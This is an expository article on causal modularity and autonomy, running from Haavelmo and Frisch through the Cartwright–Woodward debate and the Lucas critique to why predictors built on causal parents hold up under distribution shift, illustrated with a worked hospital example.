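# Causal modularity and prediction under distribution shift

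## What does it mean to change one causal mechanism and leave the rest alone?

A system is causally modular if changing one of its mechanisms leaves the others unchanged. A mechanism is the process that determines one variable from its direct causes and chance, such as how water and fertiliser affect a plant's height. Economists began discussing causal modularity in the 1930s under the name "autonomy", and both terms are still used. The property matters in statistics and machine learning because predictive models often have to work on data unlike their training data. For example, a hospital may buy a model trained at another hospital, or a bank may score this year's borrowers with last year's model. If only some of the mechanisms behind the data differ between the two settings, there is reason to expect a model that relies only on the others to keep working.

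### The throttle and the engine

The usual illustration is a car, which Trygve Haavelmo (1944) used in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his monograph on probability in econometrics. He imagined a driver on a flat, dry road who presses the gas pedal to various depths and records the top speed at each. The resulting curve may be accurate enough to drive by, but it holds only while many other conditions hold, and a fault or change in any working part of the car can make it wrong. The laws of thermodynamics and friction describe parts of the engine regardless of what happens in the other parts, so Haavelmo concluded that they have a great deal of autonomy and the curve has very little.

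He made the idea more precise by considering all the structures an economy might have, and among them those in which a given relation holds. The larger the second group is relative to the first, the more autonomous the relation. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on which changes one considers. It also differs from persistence, because a relation with little autonomy can hold for decades if nothing disturbs it. For the same reason, the throttle curve would keep fitting the results of further tests on the same road.

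Haavelmo credited the term "autonomy", and many of the ideas around it, to Ragnar Frisch, who had written a memorandum for a conference at Cambridge in July 1938 in response to Jan Tinbergen's statistical models of the business cycle. In the memorandum's introduction, which appears in Hendry and Morgan (1995), *Autonomy of Economic Relations*, Frisch praised the work highly but objected that Tinbergen more or less took it for granted that equations fitted to data are of the same nature as the equations of theory. Kawalec (2017), in *On the origin and meta-principles of causal inference*, traces the core of Frisch's thinking to a 1929 paper and credits Haavelmo with the first use of "autonomy" in print.

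Haavelmo gives an algebraic version of the car example in the same chapter. Suppose several equations jointly determine several economic variables, given other variables from outside the system. Solving the equations expresses each economic variable in terms of the outside variables alone, and the solved equations describe the data just as well as the originals. If one of the original equations is then replaced, the other originals still hold, but the solved equations will in general all be wrong, because each one combines the originals. Haavelmo added that no mathematical test can show which system is the original. Identifying it requires knowledge of the phenomena, and he called the construction of autonomous relations an art.

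### Structural causal models and interventions

The modern form of Haavelmo's system is the structural causal model. Each variable has one equation, which sets its value from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for every influence that the model doesn't represent as a separate variable. The model also includes a probability distribution for the noise terms.

Take three quantities for patients who arrive at a hospital with an infection: the bacterial load X₁, the severity of the illness Y, and the level X₂ of a blood marker that rises as patients get sicker. Expressed as deviations from their averages, let them follow

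X₁ := U

Y := X₁ + V

X₂ := Y + W

where U, V and W are independent, normally distributed noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. The sign := means that the right-hand side sets the left-hand side, so the equations do not permit the rearranging that ordinary algebra allows. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Severity has the load as its only parent, the marker has severity, and the load has none. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, here X₁ → Y → X₂. Usage varies a little: as *Causal Inference* (2025) notes, some authors reserve the term "structural causal model" for models with independent noise and others do not. The independence is a real restriction. If the patient's age affected both load and severity and the model left age out, U and V would be correlated.

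An intervention is a change to one or more of these equations from outside the system. The simplest kind sets a variable to a fixed value. Suppose a drug brings every patient to a severity of −2. This replaces the equation for Y with Y := −2, written do(Y = −2) in the literature, and leaves the other two equations unchanged. The marker becomes −2 + W. The load keeps its old distribution, with an average of 0, because the drug doesn't affect the bacteria patients arrived with. Among patients who have a severity of −2 without the drug, the average load is −1, because mild cases tend to come from light infections. The model therefore gives different predictions for observing a severity of −2 and for setting it.

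Other interventions alter a variable's equation without cutting the variable off from its parents. The laboratory might adopt an assay that responds twice as strongly to severity with the same amount of noise, so that X₂ := 2Y + W. Or it might adopt one that responds just as strongly as the old assay but has more measurement error, so that the variance of W rises from 1 to 4. *Causal models for dynamical systems* (2020) contrasts a statistical model, which describes one distribution, with a causal model, which describes a distribution for each intervention it covers.

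Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces this procedure to Haavelmo's 1943 paper. Haavelmo wanted to predict consumption if the government held national income fixed. He added an adjustable term for government spending to the income equation and kept the equations for consumption and investment. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold went further and deleted the manipulated variable's equation. In a graph, the same operation removes the arrows that point into that variable, and this became the do-operator.

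An intervention does not require an experimenter. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997), a philosophical account of causal explanation, sets four conditions for an ideal intervention on a variable X for testing its effect on Y. The intervention must account entirely for the change in X, affect Y only through X, leave the relations between Y and its other causes unchanged, and be uncorrelated with those other causes. A bad winter that raises bacterial loads, for example, counts as an intervention on X₁ provided that it affects severity only through the load. If it also fills the wards so that patients wait longer for treatment, it has changed a second mechanism.

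### Which factors change together

The same structure appears in the probabilities. When the graph has no cycles and the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

For the patients, this gives P(x₁, y, x₂) = P(x₁) P(y | x₁) P(x₂ | y), where each factor represents one mechanism. Modularity is the claim that intervening on a mechanism changes only its own factor. A new assay, for example, changes P(x₂ | y) but not P(x₁) or P(y | x₁). *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) defines the same property for structural equations, which are autonomous if replacing one through an intervention leaves the others unchanged.

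This claim has content because the same distribution can be factored in other ways. Starting from the marker and working backwards, for example, gives P(x₂) P(y | x₂) P(x₁ | y). For the patients of a single hospital, this product and the causal one are equally correct, and in this linear Gaussian example no amount of data from that hospital would be evidence for one over the other. The two products differ in which of their factors change under an intervention. The table shows how the six factors respond to two interventions, one that raises the variance of the load from 1 to 4 and one that does the same to the variance of the noise in the marker.

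| Factor | Original hospital | More variable loads | Noisier assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(x₁) | variance 1 | **variance 4** | variance 1 |
| P(y given x₁) | mean x₁, variance 1 | mean x₁, variance 1 | mean x₁, variance 1 |
| P(x₂ given y) | mean y, variance 1 | mean y, variance 1 | **mean y, variance 4** |
| P(x₂) | variance 3 | **variance 6** | **variance 6** |
| P(y given x₂) | mean 2x₂/3, variance 2/3 | **mean 5x₂/6, variance 5/6** | **mean x₂/3, variance 4/3** |
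| P(x₁ given y) | mean y/2, variance 1/2 | **mean 4y/5, variance 4/5** | mean y/2, variance 1/2 |

Each intervention changes one entry in the causal factorisation (the first three rows), but in the backward factorisation the first intervention changes all three entries and the second changes two. The slope of severity on the marker is the covariance of Y and X₂ divided by the variance of X₂, and this ratio is 2/3 in the original hospital. It depends on both the load and the assay, so a change to either one changes the slope. The marker's variance doubles in both cases, so its distribution can't be used to tell the two changes apart.

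Woodward describes the same entanglement in an example from the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan, in which two variables influence each other and each also has an outside cause. Solving the system for the two variables in terms of the outside causes alone gives new equations that fit the same data. But each coefficient in the new equations is a function of several original coefficients, so changing one original coefficient shifts several of the new ones. If the new equations were the true ones, changing one of their coefficients would shift several of the original ones. Woodward concludes that among models that fit the same observations, at most one has coefficients that can change separately, and he takes this as a reason to regard that model as the causal one.

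Philosophers and economists dispute whether real systems have separately changeable parts at all. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) lists the invariance of untargeted mechanisms as a separate assumption and points out that adaptation within a system can violate it. A causal relation may also hold only over a limited range. In Woodward's example, the equation that links a plant's height to water and fertiliser holds under modest changes in either, but fails if someone heats the plant to 1000°C. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) concludes more generally that invariance always refers to a particular set of changes.

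### Environments and shifts

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital or a year, that yields data from one distribution. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, give the example of a clinical study across several hospitals. Because the hospitals' workflows and patient populations differ, a variable can look important in the hospitals studied but fail to support prediction in a new one. Peters and colleagues treat such differences as the result of interventions, which need not be planned or have known targets. Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on. The variables whose mechanisms differ between two environments form the shift set.

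*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) uses "modularity" to mean that no environment intervenes on the equation of the outcome. This assumes more than modularity in the sense above, which says only that changing the load or the assay does not change how load produces illness. Under that weaker assumption, the new hospital could still have a better treatment, and so a different mechanism for severity. Whether the outcome belongs to the shift set is an empirical question about the two hospitals.

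Machine-learning researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the outcome given the features does not. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients while the risk of a fracture at any given age stays the same. Under label shift, the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of the features given the outcome does not, as when influenza spreads in winter but produces the same symptoms in those who have it. The mechanism that produces the outcome can also change, as when a new drug lowers the death rate among patients who look the same on admission as earlier patients did.

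The category a shift falls into depends on the predictor's features as well as on what changed in the world. When loads become more variable, a predictor that uses the load faces covariate shift, because P(y | x₁) stays the same. A predictor that uses only the marker faces label shift, because the spread of severity has changed and P(x₂ | y) has not. The noisier assay fits none of the three categories for a predictor that uses both load and marker. It changes the distribution of the outcome given the features and that of the features given the outcome, but leaves the mechanism that produces the illness intact. The shift set, which here contains only the marker, describes this change better.

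What a shift does to a predictor shows up in its risk, meaning its expected loss in a given environment. With squared error, the risk of a predictor f in environment e is

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[(Y − f(X))²]

where X stands for whichever features f uses. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the predictor with the lowest average loss on the pooled training data. It takes no account of causal roles. Given plenty of data from the original hospital and both features, ERM arrives at (X₁ + X₂)/2, which has a risk of 1/2. The best predictor from the load alone is X₁ itself, with a risk of 1, so the marker halves the error. In the hospital with more variable loads both risks are the same as before, and using the marker still pays. In the hospital with the noisier assay the first predictor's risk rises to 5/4 while the second stays at 1.

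So modularity held in both new hospitals, but relying on the cause alone was the better choice in only one. When does modularity make predictions reliable in a new environment, and when is that reliability worth the loss in accuracy?

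## Do real systems have mechanisms that can be changed separately?

The hospitals in the example were modular by stipulation. People disagree about whether real hospitals, engines and economies are modular, and the disagreement is hard to follow because they use the word for several different claims.

### Four claims under one name

Modularity is the claim that each mechanism can, in principle, change alone, which is different from the claim that a mechanism keeps its form whatever values its inputs take. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward call a closely related property "level invariance". *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Nancy Cartwright, 2007) explains that an equation has this property if it still holds when someone intervenes on its input variables. *What Is a Mechanism?* (Woodward, 2002) describes a block sliding down a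 slope. The friction on the block equals a constant times the force that presses the block and slope together. This holds approximately while the force varies within limits, and fails when the force becomes very large. Greasing the slope changes the friction but not the pull of gravity, so the two mechanisms can change separately even though the friction equation holds only within a limited range.

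Modularity does imply level invariance at some input values. A mechanism's inputs are produced by other mechanisms, and if changing those mechanisms leaves the original one intact, it must keep the same form at the input values that result. But modularity requires only that some such changes be possible, so it implies invariance only at the values those changes produce.

Dominik Janzing, Jonas Peters and Bernhard Schölkopf add a claim about information in their principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the mechanisms of a system neither influence nor inform one another. One way to make "inform" precise is to require that knowing one factor of the causal factorisation does not allow a shorter description of another. This condition can fail even when modularity holds. Suppose a laboratory buys an assay whose sensitive range fits the severities its doctors usually see. The assay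 then carries information about the patients, yet the laboratory could replace it without changing how ill they are. The absence of shared information does not imply modularity either, because it is a fact about the system as it stands and does not show what would happen if a mechanism were changed.

Finally, under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues, natural changes tend to alter only a few mechanisms. Some methods for adapting a model to a new environment rely on this hypothesis. A rival hypothesis is that many small shifts are the norm. None of the other claims implies sparsity. For example, a new hospital may differ in its patients, treatments and assay all at once, although each could have changed alone. Sparsity does require some modularity, because some mechanisms must be able to stay the same when others change.

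Prediction from causes needs something more specific than any of these. A predictor of severity relies on the mechanism for severity staying the same between training and use, and on that mechanism keeping its form at the new values of its inputs. It does not require that someone could, in principle, change every mechanism in the hospital alone. Modularity makes the first condition possible and sparsity makes it likely, but neither guarantees it for a given hospital. If the claim about information holds, learning that the new hospital's patients have higher bacterial loads gives no clue as to whether its treatments differ too.

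### Causes as handles

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defended modularity as part of what causal claims mean. They started from the idea that people can use causes to manipulate effects. If X causes Y, then an ideal intervention on X, which leaves the other influences on Y alone, is a way to change Y. Hausman had given a practical reason for this view in 1998, which Cartwright (2001) quotes in *Modularity*. He argued that knowing which events regularly go together is enough for a spectator, but someone who acts needs to know what will result from the action.

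On Woodward's account of mechanisms, calling two processes distinct components means that a change to one need not interfere with the other. If changing the generalisation that describes one component automatically changes the generalisation that describes another, Woodward takes this as a sign that someone has divided the mechanism into the wrong parts.

Hausman and Woodward then used modularity to argue for the causal Markov condition, on which most methods of causal inference depend. Under this condition, each variable is statistically independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. For example, the blood marker should be unrelated to the bacterial load among equally ill patients. If severity also raises body temperature, the marker and temperature will be correlated across the whole ward but not among equally ill patients.

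The Markov condition permits the causal factorisation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* explains. Suppose we list the variables so that causes come before effects. By the rules of probability, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given all the variables before it. Those earlier variables include its parents and none of its effects, so the condition lets us drop all of them except the parents.

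Hausman and Woodward's argument for the Markov condition runs roughly as follows. When the parents of X are held fixed, any variation left in X comes from its own noise term. That term can affect Y only through X and has no connection with the other causes of Y, so the variation it produces is as good as an intervention on X. If Y varied along with X, X would therefore be a cause of Y. So if X does not cause Y, the two are independent given the parents of X. Hausman and Woodward concluded that anyone who gives up the Markov condition must also give up the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

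An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by Woodward, helps to show why they cared. Suppose that

Y := aX + U

Z := bX + cY + V

with independent noise terms. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, where d = b + ac and W = cU + V. Like Haavelmo's solved equations, the new one fits the data equally well, but anyone who reads it causally will wrongly conclude that setting Y has no effect on Z. The mistake leaves a trace. Given X, the variables Y and Z still vary together, because U is present in both, and so the Markov condition fails for the mistaken graph. If the condition holds for the true graph, failures of this kind are a way of discovering that a graph is wrong.

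### Toasters and sealed boxes

Cartwright thinks that modularity is a special feature of some causal systems, and distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, for any given effect, there is a possible alternative system in which only the law for that effect is different. In the second, each effect has its own cause, which can move it through its whole range whatever values the other effects take. The 2001 paper is about the second form. In a linear system, it means that every equation has its own noise term, that the noise terms are independent, and that none of them is always zero. Cartwright calls such systems "epistemically convenient" because randomised experiments work so easily on them.

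The main counterexample is Cartwright's toaster. When the toast is done, a catch releases a lever, which moves the rack and breaks an electrical circuit. Cartwright's premises are that the lever's movement causes the rack's movement, which hardly anyone would deny, and that the rack has no cause of its own. The rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster is intact, it goes exactly where the lever goes. If every effect in a causal system had to have its own cause, the lever would not count as moving the rack. Cartwright concludes that causation does not require modularity.

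Hausman argues in defence that the causes people usually name are incomplete. A complete cause also includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances, and two effects of one lever will seldom share all of these. The bolts might then be the rack's private cause. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes this a toaster of a certain design. They explain why the law linking lever and rack holds, and are not a further cause operating under that law. Even if they count as a cause, they don't behave like a noise term. In toasters built to the design, the bolts are always in place, so they don't vary. A real factory will produce some toasters with loose bolts, but there is no reason to expect loose bolts to be independent of the factory's other faults. A loose bolt also breaks the link between lever and rack, whereas the noise term in the argument must be able to add to or subtract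 from the lever's influence.

In a carburettor, another of Cartwright's examples, the shape of a single chamber helps determine several relations among the flows of air and fuel, so reshaping the chamber changes those relations together.

Cartwright also asks whether it is impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse, or a device sealed in a vacuum so that opening the cover disturbs every part at once. Such devices may be impossible, but not in the way a perpetual motion machine is. It would also be odd if sealing a box stopped the processes inside from being causal. Whether one event causes another should depend on how the two are related, but modularity makes it depend on how the cause came about.

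Cartwright uses a short calculation to argue that causal knowledge can be tested and used even when causes can't be changed separately. Suppose that swallowing a pill raises the level of a drug in the blood by b₁ units, and that each unit improves recovery by c₁ points. The pill also reassures patients, which helps them recover. Dividing the total improvement by b₁ then gives c₁ + A, where A is the improvement through other routes divided by b₁. If b₁ is 2, c₁ is 3 and reassurance adds 4 points, the total is 10 and the ratio is 5, so A is 2. An experimenter who knows A can subtract it to find c₁. One who assumes that the pill works only through the drug also needs to know A, because the assumption is that A is 0. Medical researchers don't need to change the drug level alone, because they give the control group a dummy pill, which balances the reassurance between the groups.

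Woodward's main answer is that separate changes need not be possible in practice. The moon causes the tides, although any physical process that moved the moon would probably also affect the tides directly. Newtonian theory determines what would happen to the tides if only the moon's position were different, which is enough according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. This answer handles the bomb and the sealed device fairly well. For the toaster, the natural reply is the one about wrong parts, since the lever and rack are a single component as long as the bolts hold.

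That reply makes modularity impossible to refute with examples like the toaster, because any failure of the parts to change separately becomes a reason to redraw them. Modularity is then more a standard for good descriptions than a discovery about the world. A hospital analyst has less freedom to choose the parts, because the variables are the ones in the records. It remains unclear whether those variables correspond to parts that change separately.

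### The argument restated

Cartwright's criticism of the step from modularity to the Markov condition had more effect. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward acknowledged that it had exposed gaps in their argument and set out to rebuild it. In the new version, modularity means that intervening on one variable does not change the probability distribution of another given its parents. In a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they defended the expectations behind the argument. People who think of causes as means of manipulating their effects do not expect correlations to arise spontaneously. They also expect the dependencies found under intervention to be related in a regular way to those that hold when nobody intervenes.

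These expectations are harder to defend when causes act probabilistically. Cartwright imagines a factory that succeeds in making a chemical 80% of the time and releases a pollutant exactly when it succeeds. Given that the factory is running, the probability of getting both is 0.8. If running the factory is the only parent of each, the Markov condition requires the two to be independent given that the factory is running, so the probability of both should be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Hausman and Woodward doubt that any real factory is like this. A fuller description, including the temperature and the purity of the ingredients, would presumably show what determined the outcome of each batch, and the chemical and pollutant would be independent given those factors.

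That answer is harder to give in quantum physics. When an unstable molecule splits in two, the halves fly off in opposite directions, and on some interpretations nothing about the molecule beforehand determines which directions. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case breaks the Markov condition or its causal structure has been misdescribed. This disagreement matters little for hospital records, because an unrecorded common cause and a common cause with truly random effects leave the same unexplained correlation, and the unrecorded cause is far more likely.

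Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, also rejected the restated argument. One objection is that its premise is that a relation which passes a certain test by manipulation is causal, rather than the converse, that causes can be used to manipulate effects. The outline above supports this reading, since it uses only the step from "Y changes when someone intervenes on X" to "X causes Y". Cartwright also held that the proof is invalid, and that the kind of testability it requires is available without the Markov condition.

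Even a charitable version of the argument has a gap. It compares X with one non-effect at a time, but the Markov condition requires X to be independent of all its non-effects jointly. For example, if we toss two fair coins and record whether they match, the record is independent of each coin separately but completely determined by the two together. A stronger form of modularity, about whole sets of variables, closes the gap, but assuming it means assuming much of the conclusion.

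So the Markov condition looks more like a further assumption, plausible for most systems of ordinary size, than a consequence of what "cause" means. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives a different explanation of why causal inference works. He starts from structures of laws in which the terms that enter from outside are independent, so independence has the basic role that Hausman and Woodward gave to manipulation.

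### What a successful test shows

Cartwright accepts that level-invariant equations are causal laws and considers this thesis useful in practice. The 2001 paper states three theorems to this effect for epistemically convenient systems with linear, deterministic laws. The theorems assume, among other things, that quantities are functionally related only if the causal laws make them so.

According to the main theorem, a true regression equation is causally correct if and only if it gives the right change in the outcome whenever the noise term of any variable on its right-hand side changes and all other noise terms stay fixed. For the patients from the original hospital, the best linear predictor of severity from load and marker was (X₁ + X₂)/2. If the marker's noise term W rises by 1, so does the marker. The equation then gives a rise of 1/2 in severity, but severity does not change, so the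 equation is not causally correct.

If the load's noise term U is raised by 1 instead, load, severity and marker all rise by 1, and the equation correctly gives a rise of 1. An investigator who could vary only the loads would find nothing wrong with the equation. Invariance identifies a causal claim only when the tests change every variable in it, and hospitals that differ only in their patients would not provide such tests.

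Cartwright also points out that applying the theorem requires knowing how a change in each noise term affects all the variables on the right-hand side, and so how those variables affect one another. If none of them causes any other, each coefficient can be checked separately. Otherwise the investigator needs a complete set of hypotheses about the system, and if all the changes they predict occur, all the hypotheses are correct. The second case applies here, because the load affects the marker through severity.

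### A bathtub at equilibrium

The theorems assume that someone has already written down equations for a modular system. In 1994 Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon used a bathtub to study what happens to a causal description when a system settles down. Water enters from the tap at a rate Q_in and leaves through the drain at a rate Q_out. The difference between the two changes the depth D. Depth determines the pressure P at the drain, and the pressure and the size K of the drain determine the outflow. In convenient units,

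dD/dt = Q_in − Q_out

P := D

Q_out := K × P

With Q_in = 6 and K = 2, the water settles at a depth of 3, where the outflow is also 6. Someone who only ever sees the settled tub might describe it with different equations:

Q_out := Q_in

P := Q_out / K

D := P

Simon's causal ordering method, which ranks variables by the order in which the equations determine them, produces this arrangement, in which the arrows between depth, pressure and outflow are reversed.

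The settled equations are right for some interventions. If a plumber widens the drain to K = 3, the equations give an outflow of 6 and a depth of 2, which is where the water ends up. But suppose someone holds the depth at 5 by adding or removing water with a bucket. This replaces the last equation, and the other two still give a pressure of 3 and an outflow of 6. In the tub, the pressure goes to 5 and the outflow to 10. Outflow matches the tap's inflow only when the depth is free to adjust, and here the depth is held fixed.

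The tub's physical processes are modular here, even though the description of its settled state is not. This fits Woodward's diagnosis that the description uses the wrong parts. That diagnosis is less helpful to anyone whose data all come from systems near equilibrium, as measurements of body temperature or market prices often do, because such data may not reveal the problem. How much predictions suffer depends on what changes. Q_in/K will still give the correct depth once the water settles, as long as only the tap and the drain change.

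### People who learn the policy

A better choice of equations restores modularity in the bathtub example. Robert Lucas described a harder case in 1976, in a critique of the models economists used to advise governments. The models contained equations for how people behave, fitted to past data. But people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the behaviour equations as well as the policy equation.

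A simple case shows the effect. Suppose output exceeds its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

y = (π − πᵉ)/2

where y is the percentage by which output exceeds normal, π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. For years inflation averages 2% and people expect 2%. An economist who has no data on expectations will find that y = π/2 − 1. This suggests that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. If inflation happened to reach 6% in a single year, to everyone's surprise, that would be correct. But if the government adopts 6% as its regular policy, people come to expect it, and output returns on average to normal. The fitted equation has become y = π/2 − 3. In fuller versions of the theory the slope changes too, because people respond less to inflation once it becomes erratic.

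The fitted equation therefore had level invariance, since it held at unusual values of its input as long as the policy stayed the same. But it lacked modularity with respect to policy, because changing the mechanism that produced inflation also changed the equation for output. So evidence that a relation holds over a wide range of input values is not evidence that it will still hold when the mechanism producing those values changes.

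Economists responded by building models on preferences and technology, which they hoped would not change with policy. In the example, the equation that includes expected inflation holds under both policies, and a separate mechanism determines expectations. But expectations are hard to measure, and whether people's preferences are stable is an empirical question. The same problem arises on a small scale when a bank starts to score applicants on how many credit cards they hold. Some applicants will close accounts to improve their scores, and the old relation between cards and default may not last.

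### Stating where a mechanism applies

In the bathtub and in the economy, an equation held under some changes and failed under others, and nothing in the equation indicated which. *Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) includes this information in its definition of a mechanism. A mechanism there consists of a rule that gives a probability distribution for each setting of the parents, a set of data points to which the rule applies, a map from each of those points to its parents, and a symmetry. The symmetry is a group of transformations that leave the mechanism unchanged and can take any point in the set to any other. For patients in one hospital, the transformations might reorder the patients, and for a time series, they might move forward in time. Every data point belongs to exactly one mechanism's set.

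An intervention is a mechanism that the analyst already knows, so it needs no separate treatment. Rabel and Runge illustrate this with a factory process that repeats three steps, one of which the owner wants to replace. Data from the running process provide the mechanisms for the steps that stay, and trials of the new equipment provide the mechanism for the replacement. Combining these mechanisms gives a forecast for the upgraded process before anyone has observed it.

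Two of their assumptions affect the hard cases. The graph that links individual data points must have no cycles, so analysts must either model a system with feedback over time, with its starting state made explicit, or treat each loop as a single unit. For the bathtub, the first option means modelling the depth from moment to moment. They also assume that analysts apply a learned mechanism only to input values that the data cover, and they note that other approaches usually rely on this condition without stating it. This limits level invariance, because a friction equation learned from light blocks cannot be assumed to hold for heavy ones.

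The formalism assumes that mechanisms are invariant, so it does not settle the argument between Cartwright and Woodward. It does require the analyst to specify the region where each mechanism holds. An analyst who uses the original hospital's severity mechanism in a new hospital assumes that both hospitals' patients belong to the same region. If the new hospital treats its patients differently, they belong to another region with its own mechanism, which the analyst cannot learn from the original hospital's records.

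## Why should a predictor built on causes survive a shift?

A shared mechanism for the outcome is one of four premises in the argument for predicting from causes. A causal predictor, which uses only the parents of the outcome, carries over to a new environment if:

1. the mechanism for the outcome is the same in both environments;
2. the data include every parent of the outcome, or the missing parents are independent of the recorded ones and have the same distribution in both environments;
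3. both environments measure the variables in the same way;
4. the parents' new values lie in the range where the analyst learned the function, or the analyst has grounds for extrapolating to them.

### From the premises to a stable prediction

Let X stand for the recorded parents of the outcome Y, and Z for the missing ones. In environment e, the distribution of the outcome given the recorded parents is an average over the missing ones:

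Pₑ(y | x) = ∫ Pₑ(y | x, z) Pₑ(z | x) dz

The factor Pₑ(y | x, z) is the outcome's mechanism, which does not change. The factor Pₑ(z | x) equals Pₑ(z) because the missing parents are independent of the recorded ones. Pₑ(z) is the same in both environments because the missing parents keep their distribution. Neither factor depends on e, so P(y | x) is the same in both environments. If no parents are missing, P(y | x) is itself the outcome's mechanism, so it does not change.

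This result concerns true quantities and exact distributions, but in practice analysts fit a predictor to a finite sample and give it recorded numbers as input. The argument therefore also needs the premises about measurement and range.

No other feature appears in the derivation. According to *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023), Haavelmo was the first to formalise the point that a prediction from direct causes is invariant under interventions on the other variables.

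The risk can change even if P(y | x) stays the same. With squared error, the risk of the best predictor from the parents is the variance of Y given x, averaged over the values of x in the new environment. For the patients in the earlier example, this variance is 1 at every load, so the risk is 1 in every environment. If severity varied more among heavily infected patients, the predictor would make larger errors on average in a hospital with many of them, even though no other predictor based on the load could do better.

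Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, use invariant feature sets. Given the features in such a set, the outcome has the same conditional distribution in every environment considered. The outcome's causal parents form an invariant set if the environments arise from interventions on one structural causal model with independent noise, and no intervention targets the outcome. An analyst with data from several hospitals can test whether a set is invariant across those hospitals, but not whether it will be invariant in the next one, however much data those hospitals provide. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that without an untestable assumption of this kind, nothing nontrivial follows about an unobserved environment.

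### What breaks when a premise fails

In the earlier example, the causal predictor of severity is the load, X₁. Suppose the new hospital has a treatment that lowers everyone's severity by 2, so that Y := X₁ − 2 + V. The causal predictor's risk then rises from 1 to 5. If instead the new hospital's care is less consistent, so that the variance of V rises from 1 to 4, X₁ is still the best prediction from the load, but its risk rises to 4.

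A missing parent can do damage even when the outcome's mechanism stays the same. Suppose that age A raises both the load and the severity, and that nobody recorded it:

X₁ := A + U

Y := X₁ + A + V

where A, U and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A high load now suggests an old patient, so the best prediction from the load is 3X₁/2, with a risk of 3/2. In a new hospital most infections come from surgery, and the load has the same variance as before but no connection with age. The equation for severity has not changed. The old predictor's risk nevertheless rises to 5/2, because a high load no longer says anything about age.

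Even if age were independent of the load in both hospitals, its distribution would still matter. A hospital whose patients had an average A of 1 instead of 0 would have more severe cases at every load. Independence is a slightly stronger premise than the derivation needs, since P(z | x) only has to stay the same. But when missing and recorded parents are related, changing the recorded parents' mechanisms will usually alter that relation.

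*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the regression of the outcome on its recorded parents, here 3X₁/2, from the causal function, which is the part of the outcome's equation that depends on the recorded features, here X₁. The two coincide when no common cause is hidden. Predicting with the causal function gives an error of A + V, and so a risk of 2 in both hospitals. This risk is higher than the regression's in the original hospital and lower in the new one. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) reports the same pattern for linear models in which interventions add something to the variables. With hidden common causes, the conditional distribution of the outcome is no longer invariant, but the risk of the causal function is, provided that nothing intervenes on the outcome. However, the original hospital's records show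 a slope of 3/2, so finding the causal slope of 1 takes an experiment or some other source of causal information.

Differences in measurement are sometimes easy to repair. If the new laboratory reports loads in units half as large, every recorded number doubles and the causal predictor's risk rises to 2, but converting the units fixes this. Random error is harder to correct, even when both laboratories have the same amount. Suppose each adds an independent error with variance 1 to the true load. The recorded load is then only a proxy for the parent, and the slope of severity on it is 1/2 when the true loads have variance 1 and 4/5 when they have variance 4. The hospital with more variable loads therefore poses a problem for the causal predictor, which it did not when loads were measured exactly.

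The last premise concerns the range of the training data. Suppose an analyst knows the causal function exactly wherever there are training data, but knows only that it is continuous elsewhere. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if interventions push the features well outside the training range, then for any predictor and any number c, some model fits the training distribution perfectly and gives that predictor a worst-case risk at least c above the best attainable. This is possible because continuity alone doesn't limit how far the function can rise or fall outside the training range.

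Stronger assumptions about the function restore the guarantee. If it is linear, or if it is smooth and continues in a straight line beyond the data, its values inside the range determine its values outside. A limit on its steepness gives a partial guarantee. If the steepness never exceeds K, two functions that agree on the training range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a point a distance δ from the nearest training value, so their squared difference is at most 4K²δ². Christiansen and colleagues obtain the same quantity as a bound on the excess worst-case risk when every intervention makes the features independent of the hidden variables. With K = 1, a load half a unit beyond the data adds at most 1 to the risk, as much as the noise in severity does, while a load two units beyond could add up to 16.

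Real samples always have a finite range, so every application involves either extrapolating beyond it or deciding not to. The hospital example avoids this problem only because its equations are defined to be linear.

### The worst case

The argument so far shows that a causal predictor will keep its accuracy, but not that it is better than other predictors. A separate result compares predictors by their risk in the least favourable environment.

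Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider all environments in which the outcome has the same distribution given its parents, whatever happens to the other features. A technical condition also requires the distributions to have densities of the same kind. They prove that no continuous function of all the features has a smaller worst-case risk across these environments than the conditional mean of the outcome given its parents.

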